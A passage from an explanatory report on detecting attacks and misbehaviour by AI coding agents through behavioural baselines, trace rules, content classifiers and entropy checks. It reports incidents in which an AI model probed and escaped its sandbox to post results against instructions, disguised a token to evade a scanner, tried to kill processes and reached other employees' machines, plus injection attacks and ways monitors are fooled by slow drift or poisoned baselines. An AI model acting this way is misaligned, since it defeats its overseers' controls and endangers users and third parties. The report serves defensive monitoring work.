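If the session came from the baseline, G would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of call types. 5% of ordinary sessions would then exceed 7.8, and 1% would exceed 11.3. This session exceeds the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold.

The approximation is rough because the baseline predicts only one network call in 20, and the usual rule of thumb is to have at least five expected calls in each category. An exact calculation for the network calls alone gives a 0.26% chance of five or more. That figure overstates the evidence a little, since it tests a category that already looked odd. With the same mix over 100 calls, G would be about 49, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

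Both calculations assume that each call is independent of the one before, but a coding agent's calls aren't. When *IDE-Bench* (2026) ran 15 models on software tasks, the most common pair of successive calls was two terminal commands. Five network calls in a row may reflect one decision, such as retrying a failed download, in which case they are weaker evidence than five separate decisions.

The threshold on the divergence also has to depend on session length, because short sessions differ more from the baseline by chance, just as the share of heads tends to be further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. In the example, a threshold of 0.011 bits would flag 5% of ordinary 500-call sessions but about 95% of ordinary 20-call sessions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a false positive rate of about 90% from this kind of mismatch in sample size.

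A call type that never appeared in the baseline has pᵢ = 0, so a single use makes the divergence infinite. Adding a small number to every baseline count prevents this. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. It always lies between 0 and 1 bit, and in the example it is 0.07 bits.

### The order of calls, and small shifts that persist

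Two sessions can have the same mix of calls in a very different order. A Markov model describes order by the probability of each call given the one before it. The probability of a sequence of calls a₁ to aₙ is then

P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)

Suppose that in past sessions, the next call after a read was an edit 40% of the time and a network call 1% of the time. The operator can score each step by −log₂ of its probability, so that unlikely steps score high. The edit scores 1.3 bits and the network call scores 6.6.

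Long sequences have lower probabilities than short ones, so the monitor has to divide the total score by the number of steps. But the average can hide a single strange step. In a 200-step session, replacing one read-then-edit with read-then-network raises the average by less than 0.03 bits. A monitor that also tracks the highest average over any ten steps would be more likely to detect it.

A Markov model also distinguishes actions only by their labels, so opening a source file and opening a file of access keys both count as reads unless the operator gives sensitive paths their own category.

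Some changes are too small to stand out in any one session but persist over many. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

After each session, the monitor adds the session's z-score to the running sum and subtracts an allowance k. The sum can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset later deviations. With k = 0.5 and an alarm at 5, ten sessions in a row at one standard deviation above average would set off the alarm, though none would come near a z-score threshold of 3. The method works equally well on steps within a long session.

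### Setting the threshold

Thresholds can be calculated from formulas such as the chi-squared one, but agent data violate the formulas' assumptions, so it is usually safer to use a percentile of past scores, as with caps. Those scores should come from clean sessions that were not used to fit the baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets its threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on trusted sessions, which requires no examples of failure. Extreme percentiles are unreliable because they depend on few scores. With 1,000 sessions, the 99th percentile depends on the ten highest.

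Fixed ratios are simpler, but their sensitivity depends on how many calls an agent usually makes. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, documentation for an AI agent platform, describes an alert when an agent's tool calls in the current hour exceed three times its hourly average. If calls arrived independently, an agent that averages one call an hour would exceed that ratio by chance in about 2% of hours, while an agent that averages 100 would have to go 20 standard deviations above its mean to trigger the alert.

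### TraceAegis: rules learned from past sessions

None of these scores measures whether a call makes sense given what earlier calls returned. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks both the order and content of an agent's calls. It uses only what a gateway between the agent and its tools can record: each tool's name, input and output, and the sequence of calls.

The system first arranges the tools in levels. One of the test agents, for example, directs patients to hospital departments by calling two triage tools and then a tool for each department the patient needs. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may call the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has held in any past session, so both department tools start at level three. If a tool came before a higher-level tool in any past session, the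 algorithm then raises the first tool to that level. It repeats this until no level changes.

The levels let the system split each session into short units. The ankle patient's session becomes two units, one from triage to orthopaedics and one from triage to psychiatry, so the order of the two departments no longer matters.

For each unit, a language model then writes a rule with conditions and an action, such as "knee pain → orthopaedics". Another prompt merges the rules of units with the same sequence of tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts knee pain or arm pain.

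TraceAegis splits each new session in the same way and flags it if any unit is new. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions in each unit with the learned rule and flags the session if they don't match. For example, a session that sends a back-pain patient to psychiatry would pass the first check, which covers the order of steps, but would fail the second because of its content.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions contained sequences that never occur in normal work, such as searching the disk for sensitive files. The other half followed familiar sequences with the wrong content. For comparison, they had each language model judge the sessions without TraceAegis. The scores are F1, the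 harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
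| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic sessions. Judging from the published precision and accuracy, it also wrongly flagged about ten of roughly 300 harmless sessions, or 3%. About half the test sessions were therefore abnormal, which makes precision far higher than it would be if attacks were rare.

In the purchasing task, the check on order was more dependable than the check on content. TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences, whichever model it used. It caught fewer of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content, from 64 with Gemma to 130 with the strongest models.

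Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent whose work is closer to coding, a vulnerability-detection agent in use at a technology company. The agent gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, checks the result at runtime and writes a report. In one attack, a configuration file in a public repository caused the agent to write the report before the runtime check. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 planted anomalies of this type (94.3%). The paper gives no false positive rate for this test.

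These agents follow fixed workflows, and their harmless sessions averaged 4.67 calls in the clinic and 9 in purchasing, compared with 45.6 in the GitHub sessions of *AgentLogs*. Coding agents also use their tools in almost any order. In *IDE-Bench*, an edit followed a read 16,847 times and a read followed an edit 16,464 times. TraceAegis's rules for levels would soon put all such tools at the top level. Each unit would then be a single call, and the order check would only test whether the agent had used that tool before.

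The levels contribute more to TraceAegis's performance than the learned conditions do. When Liu and colleagues switched off the levels in the clinic task, F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, while switching off the learned conditions lowered it only to 0.908. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis also needs labelled templates for each scenario, and general-purpose coding has no short list of scenarios. It might still suit coding agents with a narrow, repeated job, such as updating dependencies every night.

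### Whose behaviour is the baseline?

The session in the worked example looked suspicious because the baseline pooled different kinds of work. Suppose five sixths of the past sessions were bug fixes, with 2% network calls, and one sixth were dependency upgrades, with 20%. If the sessions were equally long, the pooled share would be 5%, as in the example. Five or more network calls in 20 would then occur by chance in 37% of upgrades but in about one in 26,000 bug fixes. Whether the session is unusual therefore depends on what the user asked for.

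A baseline for each type of task would solve this, but it requires classifying each task. The classification should use only the user's request, because injected text in anything the agent reads later could make a bug fix look like an upgrade.

Baselines for each repository record which folders and servers a project normally uses. Baselines for each user record working habits, though one person may fix a typo and migrate a database on the same day. Normal behaviour also depends on the agent. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 163 tool calls per task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 102 on the same tasks, so a baseline built from one would not fit the other.

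It isn't practical to separate everything. With 5 agents, 20 repositories and 6 task types there are 600 combinations, and 1,000 past sessions would provide fewer than two for each. An operator can instead blend a narrow baseline with a broad one. If a new repository has had k network calls out of n, and the broad share is p, the blended estimate is

(k + mp) / (n + m)

where m sets how many calls' worth of trust the broad baseline gets. Take p = 5% and m = 200. After 40 calls in the new repository, 8 of them to the network, the estimate is 7.5%, even though the raw share is 20%. After 2,000 calls at the same rate it has risen to 18.6%, and the broad baseline hardly matters.

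### The first days, and poisoned data

A new agent has no past sessions from which to model its normal behaviour. NabaOS uses a 24-hour learning period, when it records activity but raises no alerts, and according to its documentation, the detector misses attacks in that time. If a coding agent spends that day on one task, the record is also a poor guide to its usual work. Blending in a broad baseline or running test tasks before deployment allows some alerts from the start. Session caps can also cover this period, since they work without any history.

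An undetected attack during the learning period becomes part of the baseline. Suppose 99 past sessions made about 10 network connections each, with a standard deviation of 3. A z-score threshold of 3 then flags any session with more than 19 connections. Adding one undetected session with 1,000 connections raises the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to about 98. The threshold rises to around 315, so a session with 300 connections is not flagged. The median would still be about 10, so scores based on medians and percentiles resist a few bad sessions much better than those based on means. They don't help if an attacker can influence a large share of the sessions.

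A list of known files or tools can gain an illegitimate entry after a single use. When an agent in NabaOS first uses a new tool or path, the system raises an alert but also adds the tool or path to the known set, so later uses raise no alert. As described, the mechanism doesn't wait for anyone to decide whether the new tool or path is legitimate, although the documentation presents it as a way to handle legitimate novelties. Adding new entries only after a review would be safer.

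### When the model or its tools change

Operators often update models and tools, but a baseline stays the same unless they design it to update. A rolling baseline, which continually replaces old sessions with recent ones, adapts to legitimate changes but also to harmful ones that happen slowly enough.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent that gradually moved from mostly safe tools to mostly borderline ones over 250 steps. The score against a rolling baseline climbed to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 in the last 38 steps as the new behaviour became part of the history. The score against a baseline frozen at the start ended at 0.217, its highest level. The frozen score includes other components besides the tool mix, so the two scores aren't comparable, and the run ended long before the rolling score could fade away. The simulation used six invented tools and one random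 seed, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how fast a real baseline would adapt.

Freezing the baseline has the opposite problem, because an update can make ordinary sessions look abnormal. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gave coding agents different sets of tools and found that some added tools became part of the agents' main routine, so a new tool can change the mix of tool calls across a whole session.

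The damage from a stale baseline depends on what changed. *Structural Baselines Matter* tested a mild change that made an agent's choices on airline tasks more random. With the old baseline, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline brought it back to 0.814. Only 150 runs included the change, so differences this small may be due to chance.

New tools can do much more harm, especially if the detector keeps its original threshold. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of calls in new sessions that went to tools seen in training. They hid tool names from a simple detector until coverage fell from 100% to zero. AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.787, but the false positive rate at the original threshold rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The detector counted calls to each known tool, so a session with only unknown tools had zero for every count. Few training sessions looked like that,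 and the detector's formula shifted every such session's score towards "attack". Many harmless sessions therefore crossed the threshold, even though attacks still tended to score higher.

This detector was trained on both labelled attacks and harmless sessions, so the figures don't apply directly to a baseline built only from normal behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues largely avoided the problem in another detector by randomly replacing some tool names with "unknown" during training. Its false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. Operators can also track coverage easily in live use, because they don't need to know which sessions were attacks, and a sudden drop is a sign that the threshold needs checking.

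An operator can keep both a frozen and a rolling baseline, and have someone investigate when they diverge. *MCPShield* (2026) automates a similar comparison for the outside servers that provide an agent's tools. It gives a language model summaries of an earlier and a recent period, asks for a drift score from 1 to 5, and reminds the model that new domains or a changed number of tools can be harmless.

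For planned updates, the operator can build a new profile from test runs instead of waiting for new sessions to accumulate. Forrest and colleagues reran their standard messages on each operating system version and mail configuration, and built a separate profile for each. A team could do the same with a fixed set of coding tasks whenever it changes the model, the harness or the tools, although a few dozen agent runs cost much more than sending the 112 emails.

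## How well does behaviour monitoring tell attacks from ordinary coding?

Even a carefully maintained baseline helps only if attacked sessions look different from ordinary ones. Sultan Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, from May 2026, measured how visible attacks are in a log of tool calls. Its detectors learned from sessions labelled as attacked or harmless, which gave them more information than a baseline built from normal behaviour alone.

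### Where attacks show up in the log

Zavrak's main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which agents carry out 80 tasks with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Each attack altered the input of a tool call (for example, the path of the file to open), the output returned to the agent, or both. Most attacks (81.9%) altered both.

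The detectors received one of two descriptions of each call. The metadata description contained the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text that changes unpredictably when the text changes, so it can show that two calls had the same arguments but not that they had similar ones. The content description contained separate embeddings of the arguments and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

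Zavrak then turned each session into a graph, with a node for every call. Links joined consecutive calls and connected each call to any later call that reused part of its response. A graph neural network, which combines each call's numbers with those of the calls linked to it, classified the session as attacked or harmless. Its AUROC was 0.640 with metadata, not far above guessing, and 0.917 with content.

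The gap is so large because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the data passing through the tools rather than which tools the agent uses. If an attacker replaces the path in a file-reading call, the session still contains one read at the same point, and a log that omits the arguments looks normal.

This weakens the case for baselines that rely on the mix, order or number of calls, though perhaps not as much as 0.640 suggests. An attack that adds steps, such as reading a key and then uploading it, changes the mix. Abbasi and colleagues' call-counting detector did better than 0.640 on hijacked agents, although on different data. Zavrak's tables also give metadata results only for graph networks, and a different type of classifier did best on content. Folders and domains, two of the more useful features for a baseline, come from the arguments, so they count as content here. Zavrak did not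 test whether a few such features would do as well as embeddings of the text.

The graph itself added little. Zavrak gave a set of simpler classifiers the average and maximum of each embedding number over all the calls in a session, which discards the order of the calls. One of these classifiers, boosted trees (a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before), reached an AUROC of 0.975. The table shows results with content features, averaged over three runs.

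| Data | Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | Graph network | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| RAS-Eval | Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| RAS-Eval | Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| RAS-Eval | Boosted trees | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| ATBench | Graph network | 0.762 | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| ATBench | Random forest | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |
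| ATBench | Boosted trees | 0.758 | 64.3% | 27.4% |

The random forest and the boosted trees have almost the same AUROC on RAS-Eval, but at the thresholds Zavrak used, the random forest flagged nearly three times as many harmless sessions. A test set held only about 120 harmless sessions, so the boosted trees' false-positive rate of 7.1% corresponds to eight or nine sessions.

Every detector did much worse on ATBench, the second benchmark, which has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. Zavrak attributes this to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, which typically have two or three calls. ATBench also has 2,084 different tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval, so a detector sees few examples of each. Coding sessions are usually much longer than those in ATBench, but an agent with a shell can do at least as many different things.

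### How much of the score is about attacks?

A detector can score well on a benchmark without having learned much about attacks. Zavrak showed this by splitting RAS-Eval into training and test sessions in two ways. A random split puts sessions of the same task on both sides, while a task-disjoint split tests the detector only on tasks it has never seen. With metadata, the detector's AUROC was 0.898 on random splits and 0.640 on task-disjoint ones. With content, the same type of network scored 0.992 and 0.891.

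The detector had memorised tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the tool names can reveal which task a session belongs to. If most of the training sessions for that task were attacked, "attacked" is a good guess for the next session, whatever happened in it. All the RAS-Eval figures in the table come from task-disjoint splits. ATBench has no shared tasks, so Zavrak split it at random.

Even with a task-disjoint split, a detector could appear to detect attacks by recognising one model's way of writing. The harmless RAS-Eval sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked ones came from glm-4-flash. Zavrak trained a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions using their metadata, and it did no better than guessing. Zavrak acknowledges that this check doesn't cover the embeddings, which are more likely to carry a model's style. There were also too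 few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to repeat the experiment with that model alone. The boosted trees' score of 0.975 could therefore partly reflect how well they recognise glm-4-flash.

Recall also depended on what the attacker had altered. In one of the three runs, the graph network detected 86.9% of the attacks that changed both input and output, and 81.8% of those that changed only the output. It detected 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that changed only the input, because file paths look much alike and swapping them barely changes the embedding.

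Those 57 attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and Zavrak published no such breakdown for the boosted trees. But the weak result is for altered inputs, the category that matters most for coding agents. Zavrak notes that prompt injection ultimately shows up as altered input, because the hijacked agent makes an ordinary call with the wrong file or address in it. Altered outputs are easier to detect, partly because the log contains the attacker's own text.

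The detector also needs the complete session, so it can support an audit but can't stop an attack in progress. Neither benchmark consists mainly of coding, although RAS-Eval includes some file management.

### A detector that called nothing harmless

Zavrak also cites a much worse result, a false positive rate of 66.7% on harmless sessions, from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). The detector in that study was a language model, though Zavrak lists it as boosted trees and a random forest. Del Rosario took an eight-billion-parameter model that already specialised in security and fine-tuned it on 80,851 examples, 35,026 of which were artificial activity logs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

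Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on 70 multiple-choice security questions from 42.9% to 74.3%. Del Rosario then gave the fine-tuned model 30 logs of agent activity, half of them malicious, and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious.

| True nature of the log | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (15) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious (15) | 0 | 6 | 9 |

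The 66.7% figure comes from the model calling 10 of 15 harmless logs malicious. With so few logs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 85%. The model never used the label "benign", and it called harmless logs malicious slightly more often than it called real attacks malicious. If an operator also treated "suspicious" as an alarm, every log would trigger one.

The model labelled one harmless log of everyday software work as privilege escalation. In that log, an agent copied a repository, ran the tests, built the program and deployed it to a test server. The model labelled another log only "suspicious", although the agent in it had read a system's password file and then contacted a server named as the attacker's.

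Del Rosario argues that the model came to treat any series of steps as a threat because an estimated 90% of its training data concerned attacks. The estimate looks high, since 14,928 of the examples were about giving helpful answers in general, but logs of harmless work were certainly scarce. Del Rosario also tried a new prompt, which stated that most business workflows are harmless and included an example of each kind, but the results didn't change at all. Other prompts might still work, and retraining on equal numbers of harmless and malicious logs is still only a proposal.

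Neither study shows what false positive rate an operator should expect on real coding. The 66.7% was measured on 15 harmless logs using a model with an obvious flaw, and Zavrak's 7.1% on office-style tasks using a detector trained on thousands of labelled attacks.

### Alarms on developers' machines

Security companies have begun to publish data on the alerts that coding agents trigger on real machines. Their products mostly use fixed rules for behaviour that they associate with intruders, so in effect all software shares one baseline. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined the rules that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered on customers' Windows machines during one week of June 2026.

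Among hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% concerned access to credentials and 28.8% concerned running suspicious commands. Other rules only record an action for later analysis. Among hits on those rules, 38.5% concerned evading defences and 34.0% concerned communication like that between malware and its operator.

These are shares of rule hits, not false positive rates. A false positive rate would require the number of harmless sessions, including the many that triggered nothing. Credential access could make up 56.2% of the hits whether agents set off blocking rules on dozens of machines or tens of thousands. Sophos counted machines rather than individual events, but didn't publish the totals. They may have been small, because 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 match the three largest published shares for blocking rules (the third is 4.1%), though multiples of those numbers would fit equally well.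 Sophos says the shift in what triggers its rules is not large yet.

The clearest harmless hit Sophos describes came from an add-on that lets coding agents operate a web browser. The add-on decrypts the browser's stored login data to do this, as password-stealing programs do. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to block it. In another case, Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script that read its stored credentials, and listed the passwords saved in Windows. Sophos doesn't determine what that session was for, and it doesn't claim that every hit was harmless.

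Whether an alarm is false depends on what the detector is meant to find. An alarm about the browser add-on is false if the detector is meant to find attackers, but correct if it is meant to find programs that handle login data in a risky way. Zavrak and Del Rosario counted an alarm as correct only if an attacker was at work.

In one of Sophos's cases, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website. It used a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different tool, which another rule blocked. Security analysts used to regard such switching as a sign of a human intruder, since a simple malicious script stops when it fails. A coding agent also switches tools, because its job is to get past errors.

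If the baseline were built from agents' own sessions, both the browser add-on and the switching of tools would soon count as normal. That would remove the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss a hijacked agent that used the same add-on to steal the user's logins.

### A case that stayed open

In the Sophos cases, an analyst could often tell an attack from ordinary coding by looking at the destination or the name of the add-on. Elastic, another security company, investigated a case in which several days of data were not enough to tell the two apart.

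On 23 July 2026, Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with some of its permission prompts switched off. Programs started by the agent repeatedly contacted a login page at a temporary web address until it responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded spending figures. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The agent's session also opened a second tunnel and installed background jobs to check on the tunnels every minute and keep them running after the session ended.

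Several of Elastic's rules fired, including two for unusual network connections and one for persistence, which means arranging for a program to survive a restart. The facts are equally consistent with an intruder setting up lasting access to the machine and a developer who had built a small advertising dashboard and wanted to see it from elsewhere. Malware waits for a login page to respond when it checks in with its operator, and developers do the same to test whether a site is up. Some status messages were in Cyrillic script, which might make an analyst more suspicious but doesn't help to decide between the two explanations.

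Elastic left both explanations open. Its published evidence doesn't include the developer's request to Claude Code. A request for remote access to the dashboard would probably have explained most of the activity, while an attack would have been much more likely if the developer had only asked for a typo to be fixed. Elastic recommends keeping alerts for tunnels and persistence even when a trusted agent is responsible, reconstructing the session around each alert, and recording what the evidence can't show.

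The case also shows that an agent starting a program is weak evidence of an attack. Elastic's rule for recording such events fires on routine version-control commands. It also fired when Claude Code read its own access token from the Mac's password store, which looks like credential theft but is documented behaviour. Elastic therefore uses the rule only as context for other alarms.

### Do coding agents have a stable normal?

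These cases support a more general objection to baselines. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, argue that the usual baseline method depends on a program's code limiting what it can do. An agent can read any file, start any program and contact any server that its user can, and its actions depend on a prompt that changes every time. They consider an agent closer to a person at a keyboard than to a conventional program, and its legitimate behaviour too broad to predict. Both work for Sysdig, which sells detection rules, including rules for coding agents.

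Whether monitoring can detect an attack depends on whether enough of an agent's ordinary behaviour stays the same for the attack to stand out. Comparing agents with people doesn't settle this, because Denning's original profiles were of people, whose work also varies from day to day.

Hernández and Lo Prete recorded Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the operating-system level. All three repeated the same cycle of model calls and shell commands, with a new shell each time. One session went through five rounds in ten seconds and started programs 64 times. But a hijacked agent goes through the same cycle to carry out the attacker's instructions, so this regularity helps identify an agent but doesn't show whether someone has hijacked it. The weak results with metadata on RAS-Eval also suggest this.

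Hernández and Lo Prete chose fixed rules instead of baselines. One rule raises an alarm when an unrelated program opens the folder where an agent keeps its access tokens, and another detects agents that start with their safety prompts disabled. Varied behaviour is still a problem for fixed rules. The Mac in Elastic's case would probably have triggered the rule about safety prompts, and Elastic notes that developers use such modes to work faster. Hernández and Lo Prete still consider behavioural profiling, which relies on baselines, promising but an ongoing challenge.

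The reply to the objection is that monitors should read the content of calls and agents should have narrower jobs. Zavrak's results support reading content, which raised AUROC on RAS-Eval from 0.640 to at least 0.89 for every type of classifier. But content was also available on ATBench, where no detector scored above 0.784. Another drawback is that a coding agent's content includes source code and sometimes passwords, which the monitor would then read. A detector can also come to depend on something the attacker controls, as Abbasi and colleagues found with the length of tool outputs.

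The evidence that monitoring works better on agents with narrow jobs is more indirect. TraceAegis did well on agents with fixed workflows, but nobody has published a test of it on the same agent in a narrow and a broad role. RAS-Eval, with 34 tools, was easier than ATBench, with 2,084, but the two also differ in session length and attack type.

Zavrak's random splits only partly match the case of an agent that repeats the same jobs every night. The detector has already seen every task in both cases, and content features reached 0.992 on the random splits. But Zavrak's detector had also trained on labelled attacks on those tasks, and may have learned which tasks were usually attacked. An operator starting with only harmless sessions would have neither advantage.

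Zavrak tested whether training on harmless sessions first improves a detector. One version of the graph network learned from unlabelled harmless sessions and then from labelled ones, while another learned only from the labelled ones. With 5% of the labels, the first version had an AUROC of 0.556 on RAS-Eval and the second had 0.707. With all the labels, they were about equal, at 0.939 and 0.944. This suggests that the high scores in the study came mainly from labelled attacks, which most operators don't have. However, the test covered only one training method, so it doesn't show that baselines can't work.

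For an agent that repeats one job, a baseline of the folders, domains and commands it normally uses is probably worth having. The baseline should flag the agent opening a folder of access keys, but it may miss an attack that stays within the usual folders and domains. For an agent that does whatever a developer asks, the published evidence doesn't show that any baseline can separate attacks from ordinary work with few false alarms.

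### Checking a session against its instructions

A monitor doesn't need a stable baseline of normal behaviour if it compares what an agent does with what the user asked for. OpenAI adopted a version of this approach after trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes two incidents.

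In one case, the model had developed a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted the results on GitHub. In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, and the model disguised the token so the scanner no longer recognised it.

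OpenAI concluded that approving actions one by one was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

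To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a "small set" of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. OpenAI didn't report how many actions the monitor caught or missed, or how often it interrupted harmless work. There must have been some needless interruptions, since OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and was still adjusting it to reduce them. The reruns also didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, which makes a before-and-after comparison less exact.

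"Low severity" also includes behaviour more serious than the phrase suggests. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and this did no harm only because the command timed out. In another, it logged in to other running machines in its user's project and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason.

Missed cases are hard to count, even for a company that can read all its own logs, because nobody knows how many real cases there were. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI had acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much an earlier version of its monitoring missed in open-ended real traffic. To do so, it would need more tests with planted misbehaviour.

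A monitor can also detect attacks only when it is running. OpenAI's July post reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks after the model's return, but earlier that month other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the attack began in cybersecurity evaluations that ran without the company's misbehaviour monitors. In August, OpenAI confirmed that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. By November, the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

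OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded system's layers, which range from quick checks of the model's internal activity to an agent that investigates suspicious sessions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through the system. In the replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this attack, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Diario TI also points out that no independent validation has been published.

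A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but too slow to stop the mass deletion on a developer's machine that same month, which reportedly took 103 seconds.

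The system's first layer also checks for missed cases by sending a random 5% of the activity it passes as harmless to a second reviewer, which is a language model. If the reviewer found three real cases in that sample, the first layer would have missed about 60 in total, plus any the reviewer also missed. But internal Codex sessions skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. So for OpenAI's own coding agents, this sample can't show what the reviewer misses.

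## How is the entropy of an agent's output measured?

An entropy check scores the apparent randomness of data that an agent sends out or writes to disk. Access keys are already random, and an attacker may encrypt or encode other data to hide it or because the channel used to send it accepts only certain characters. The score comes from the string alone, so it requires no record of the agent's past behaviour and no examples of attacks.

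### From characters to bits

The usual score is Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of the characters in a string:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. A character with share p counts for −log₂ p bits each time it appears, so rare characters count for more, and H is the average over the whole string. Take the eight characters of `test_all`:

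| Character | Count | Share | −log₂ p | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| l | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| e, s, _, a | 1 each | 1/8 each | 3 | 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | | 2.5 |

Eight identical characters score 0 bits, and eight different ones score 3 bits, the most that eight characters can reach. Order makes no difference, so `abcdefgh` scores the same as any shuffled version of it.

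### What encoding does to the score

Web addresses, domain names and many file formats accept only text, so programs convert other data into text first. Hexadecimal writes each byte (eight bits) as two characters from a set of 16, the digits and the letters a to f. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64, the upper-case and lower-case letters, the digits and two symbols. A string's entropy per character is highest when it uses every character in the set equally often, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. The maximum is therefore log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character for hexadecimal and log₂ 64 = 6 for Base64.

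Neither encoding protects the data. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* notes that anyone can reverse Base64 without a key, and that developers also use it for ordinary purposes such as login tokens.

Random data comes close to the maximum entropy per character in both hexadecimal and Base64. Ordinary text stays further below it, but encoding still changes its character statistics. The word "cat" becomes 636174 in hexadecimal and Y2F0 in Base64. In hexadecimal, every lower-case letter starts with a 6 or a 7, so those two digits make up about 44% of encoded English prose. In Base64, a letter's encoding depends on its position in a group of three, which spreads the common letters over many more characters.

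Encoding a text changes its entropy score without changing its content. Long lower-case English prose has about 4.1 bits per character, compared with about 3.3 for the same prose in hexadecimal and 5.3 in Base64. These estimates use standard letter frequencies, count spaces as 18% of the text and treat neighbouring letters as independent. The score therefore measures how evenly a string uses its characters, and is a poor guide to how much information the string carries. One threshold can't serve all three versions, because a threshold of 4.5 bits would flag the Base64 version but could never flag anything in hexadecimal.

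### Why short strings score low

A string of n characters contains at most n different ones, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ n. For 20 characters the limit is 4.32 bits, so a threshold of 4.5 can never flag such a string. A string needs at least 23 characters to exceed that threshold.

Random strings score lower still, because some characters repeat by chance:

| Length | Highest possible in Base64 | Random Base64, average | Random hexadecimal, average |
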